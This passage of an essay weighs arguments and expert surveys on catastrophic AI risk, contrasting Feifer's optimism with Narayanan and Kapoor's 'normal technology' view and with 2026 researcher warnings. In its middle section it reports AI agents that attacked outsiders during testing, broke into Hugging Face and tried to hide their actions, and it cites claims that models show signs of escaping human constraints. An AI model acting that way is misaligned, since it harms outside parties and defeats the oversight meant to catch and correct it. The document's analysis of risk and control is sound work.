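The formula also treats all cases as alike, so the problem of choosing a reference class returns. Still, none of these answers is zero. If the prior allows any chance of catastrophe, a record without catastrophes can lower that chance but never eliminate it.

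Not every nonzero chance of catastrophe justifies drastic action. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and anyone who also counts future generations can make the total as large as they like. Philosophers call the extreme version of this reasoning Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the promised reward until handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. The same reasoning can support opposite policies, since giving up AI might carry a one-in-a-million chance of leaving people defenceless against some future plague. One sensible check is to ask for a mechanism and some evidence that its steps can happen. Unlike any argument about umbrellas, the argument about agents includes both, at least in part.

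A clean record is also limited as evidence because no one would survive an extinction to record it. If each of forty inventions had carried a 5% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have survived all forty about 13% of the time. Historians in those worlds would find the same clean record as historians in a world where inventions were safe, and Feifer's remark that people have survived everything ever thrown at them would be true in either world.

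Philosophers disagree about how far to discount a record for this reason. The problem hardly affects Feifer's examples, because nobody thinks novels or bicycles came close to causing human extinction. It matters much more for nuclear weapons, though historians can partly get around it by studying near misses, such as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided in September 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

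### The case for treating AI as normal

The strongest reply to all this is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They agree with Feifer that AI calls for adjustment more than alarm, but they don't rely on a list of silly panics to argue it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be "normal" in their sense and still cause a great deal of upheaval.

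Their first reason is that technology spreads slowly. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly forty years, because they had to redesign their factories around it. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, since developers can't let a car learn by crashing. If AI spreads at that pace, people will have time to go through Feifer's stages.

They also think people can keep control of very capable systems without first perfecting the systems' goals. Engineers already know how to give a program only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and shut it down automatically when it crosses a limit. Companies have commercial reasons to use these methods. Among self-driving companies, for example, Waymo was the most careful and did best, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and General Motors' Cruise lost its licence.

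Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from agents with faulty goals a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be sent back for repair, long before anybody trusted it with something important. They also cite the boat, which Clark sees as a small example of the safety problem, but they expect agents trained that way to be too ineffective in the real world to be dangerous.

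Finally, they reject numerical estimates of AI risk because there is neither a useful reference class nor a precise model to base them on. That reasoning rules out 1/42 as a forecast. It applies equally to Feifer's "almost never", which is a forecast from a reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes "what we view as the median outcome" and leaves out military AI, so someone worried about a tail risk can accept their median and remain worried. In AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters who expect much faster progress dispute six of the essay's claims, including that control is enough without well-chosen goals and that speculative risks deserve less priority. The asteroid example can support either side, because astronomers responded to a speculative 2% risk by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research, and they favour resilience,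 meaning better defences and faster recovery whatever the source of the harm. Unlike many safety researchers, they oppose restricting who may build or release powerful AI, because they think restrictions would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

After the incidents of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan changed some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. In the paperclip story, early tests catch the bad robot before it can do damage, but in July 2026 the agents attacked outsiders during the tests. Slow adoption does not protect against such attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan had already conceded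 something similar about criminals in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which notes that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt a technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that much of their view has held up. The agents' misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with ability, given enough investment and the right policies. Feifer attaches no such conditions to his optimism, but the brain's ability to adapt does not by itself put safeguards such as monitoring systems in place.

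Narayanan (2026) also argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the comparison with past technologies holds "unless and until" something breaks the continuity, such as recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. He isn't very worried about this because he expects people to remain a necessary part of the work. But in a separate note on Anthropic's measurements of AI development, he writes that people's control over AI "can break" once the loop is fully closed, and he suggests regulating that process directly.

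His opponents start from the same loop. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) summarizes their view in three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, systems far more capable than any human will quickly follow, and those systems will transform the world very soon after. The two camps disagree mainly about whether companies will take people out of the loop, and how much would change if they did. In 2025 Clark thought companies had reached the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI".

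## How to weigh warnings from AI scientists

Most people can't judge for themselves whether AI systems will soon build better AI systems without human help, so they have to decide how far to trust AI scientists. Many of those scientists are frightened, but Feifer gives several reasons not to take their fear at face value.

### Feifer's case against the experts

On Beyond Unstoppable, Angel told Feifer that the call for a pause in AI development had come "from experts in AI, not from the government". He meant an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute organised in March 2023. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people signed it, according to MIT Sloan. Angel also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently resigned from Google to warn about the technology.

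Feifer answered that the pause "doesn't exist", which was true, since the laboratories had carried on. He then said that with every technology, somebody who helped create it has a change of heart, and the media and Congress give that person more attention than the rest of the industry, which is working hard on good things. He described the alarmed experts as "a small number of people in the broader AI community" with many different agendas. He said some are sincere and others are "hysterics who benefit from hysteria". He named Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who appeared in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, as someone who makes a lot of money from people's fear.

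Hinton agreed with Feifer about the pause but was still frightened of AI. He had not signed the letter, and Fortune (2023) reported that he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" while also calling AI an existential risk that people ought to be working on very hard.

Feifer explained the mixed motives with the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 idea of "Baptists and bootleggers." When the United States prohibited alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining people, and bootleggers liked it because it gave them control of the liquor trade. Politicians could side publicly with the Baptists while the bootleggers made the money. In AI, Feifer's bootleggers are people who profit from scaring the public, and large companies that could afford to obey rules that would put their smaller rivals out of business.

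Such alliances are common, which is a good reason to read the details of any AI bill. But the bootleggers' profits didn't settle how much harm alcohol did, just as the dairy farmers' interests didn't settle whether margarine was safe.

### The comic-book precedent

Feifer's example of someone whose warning was given too much weight is a man he calls "the psychologist", who told Congress that comic books were driving children to depression and murder. This was the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, who testified before a Senate subcommittee in April 1954, the year he published *Seduction of the Innocent*. Publishers feared legislation, so that autumn they adopted their own Comics Code, which banned vampires and werewolves and required good to triumph over evil in every story. Feifer says the code squashed creative work for decades and was "a net human loss".

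He is largely right about the damage. EC Comics, which published *Tales from the Crypt*, gave up its horror titles and soon had little left but *Mad*. The last big publishers did not abandon the code until 2011. Wertham's evidence was also poor. Carol Tilley, a scholar of comics and libraries, compared his case notes with his book and reported in 2012 that he had altered and exaggerated what children told him.

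Hinton fits Feifer's pattern of an inventor who changes his mind, but Wertham doesn't, because he had no part in creating comics. According to *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), Hinton's research on neural networks became the basis of modern AI, and he has won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize. Charles Kraus is a closer parallel to Hinton, since he had worked on tetraethyl lead for years before he warned General Motors about it.

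The comics case still shows that a false alarm can do harm even when no one passes a law. The threat of a law was enough to make publishers adopt a code, and because the code was private, voters could not repeal it. An unfounded panic about AI could do far more harm, for instance by delaying medicines that AI would have helped to discover. Wertham's readers could not check his notes. People who hear a warning about AI should ask for the evidence, some of which is public, such as the investigations of the 2026 incidents.

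### How many researchers are worried

Feifer gave no figure for his "small number". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) came out in the month his interview went online. It reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

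| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Nearly everyone also answered a broader question that assumed machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 68% thought good results were more likely than bad ones. But 38%, roughly a thousand researchers, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result such as extinction.

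Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have dismissed the risk, the thousand respondents who were worried would still be one in twenty of the researchers invited. That is a minority, but more than a few defectors.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer, objecting in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. Her second point makes it unlikely that committed activists produced the result, but it also means that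 many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question.

The exact percentages also clearly depend on how the question is worded. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a higher median than those asked about AI advances in general. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves.

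For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in the summer of 2024 which one thing about AI worried them most, without using probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk. Alignment and control was named by 4%, malicious use by 11% and misinformation by 9%. Of the full sample of 4,260, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The final sample was again a small share of the people invited, about 4%.

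These results are compatible with Grace's, because a researcher can believe that extinction is possible and still worry more about other problems. Feifer was right that few researchers were preoccupied with extinction, but many more took it seriously.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, and at 2% if AI remains only a capable assistant. The 10% doesn't mean that the estimated risk has doubled from the 5% of 2023, because most of humanity could survive the catastrophe in the newer question.

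Opinion on the pace of development may have moved more. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most hopeful for humanity, and 38% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### The warnings of 2026

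In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement warns that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the American government to support international work on the technical and legal tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it does not request a pause.

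Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that he considers current models low-risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

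Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told an interviewer in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of catastrophe. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged safety-minded staff to quit. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released, though some insiders think the problem is fixable.

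The 1,171 signers work together and read one another's work, so their signatures are not independent findings. But they see the newest models months before anyone else does.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", because models at the time understood the physical world less well than a cat does. Arguments based on what AI cannot do have become less convincing over time. An academic AI researcher writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that colleagues are sure AI won't manage soon.

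Other sceptics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, accept that AI has new abilities but dispute what follows from them. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that the evidence of AI improving itself points to runaway acceleration. Many academics say little either way, which doesn't mean they are all unworried. The same academic researcher traces their caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much, and adds that some colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task but seem to live as before.

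### Who gains from alarm and from reassurance

Feifer's suspicion of motives is reasonable, but he directs it only at people who raise alarms. Safety organisations raise money by describing danger. An AI company can make its product sound powerful by calling it dangerous, and a market leader might welcome a slowdown that kept its rivals behind. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, several chief executives began calling for a slowdown in September 2026, and the Chinese side described this as a "Cold War tactic". Some of those executives may well be the bootleggers Feifer describes.

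People can also make money by reassuring others about AI. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which need customers and light regulation. Frightened executives may be less keen than hopeful ones to book Feifer's talks on adaptability. Advertisements in the same episode promoted Angel's book about thriving in an AI-driven world, "presented by Entrepreneur", the magazine Feifer edits. None of this makes Feifer insincere, just as Harris's income doesn't make Harris wrong.

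A warning deserves more credit when the person giving it has something to lose by speaking. Hinton gave up a job at Google, though at 75 he had little of his career left to lose, while Coxon had much more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he believed that refusing could cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Statements signed by employees are harder to weigh, because a slowdown might lower the value of their shares or protect their company's lead.

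Even a costly gesture, like Midgley's demonstration with the lead additive, is only evidence that someone means what they say.

### What builders of AI can foresee

Hinton and Bengio know how neural networks learn, but whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on how companies deploy it, what attackers do and how governments respond. Computer scientists have no special training in any of those. Grace and her colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting.

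In the survey, the researchers' combined answers gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but even odds that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, but it took about three. AI scientists can therefore be badly wrong without exaggerating, since they underestimated the technology in that forecast.

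Expert panels disagree as widely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be more than

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks overlap, so the implied figure is lower, but it is still hard to reconcile with the forecasts of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these forecasts imply about a 15% chance by 2031, for a much lower threshold of deaths.

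Superforecasters have an excellent record of predicting world events, but neither they nor AI specialists have a record on AI that would justify much confidence. In a 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the specialists' was 3%. The superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

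It helps to separate what the scientists say about their own work from what they predict. When people who train these systems report that they can't reliably set or check a system's goals, they are describing a problem they face every day, and others can test the claim. Their estimates of the risk, such as 10% or 50%, are guesses that mainly reflect how worried they are. Doubting those estimates, like doubting any bad forecast, is not a reason to feel safe.

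### Pausing, Congress and China

Feifer agreed in theory that AI needed regulation, but asked why he should trust "300-year-old men who can barely explain the basics of the internet". He also asked why members of Congress would be smarter than Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman is an awkward choice because, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

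Legislators can regulate a technology without understanding it as well as its makers do. Congress, for example, gave the job of inspecting aircraft to an agency that employs engineers. The executive branch can also act quickly. In June 2026, wisely or not, it used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

Feifer's worry that big companies will shape the rules to suit themselves is more serious. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by sparing small developers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

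Feifer proposed one rule of his own, that anything produced by AI should be labelled. China has required such labels since September 2025. Feifer expects China to use AI for surveillance and to press ahead whatever America does, so he thinks an American pause would only "let China define what AI does". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump resists a slowdown for much the same reason.

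Chinese officials have lately sounded less single-minded than that. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, November 2026). An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement by AI, could threaten human survival. These warnings resemble Hinton's. However, setting safety standards would not pause AI development, and the essay does not commit the government to any action.

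Feifer is right that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The main proposals now are international, but they face practical difficulties. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace but were unsure an agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Inspectors could count missile silos, but software is easy to copy and hide. However, the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could look for.

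The objection about China also assumes that whoever leads in AI will decide what it does. That is a good reason to care who leads, provided the leader can control the system. An American lead would not protect anyone from an American system that its developers could not control.
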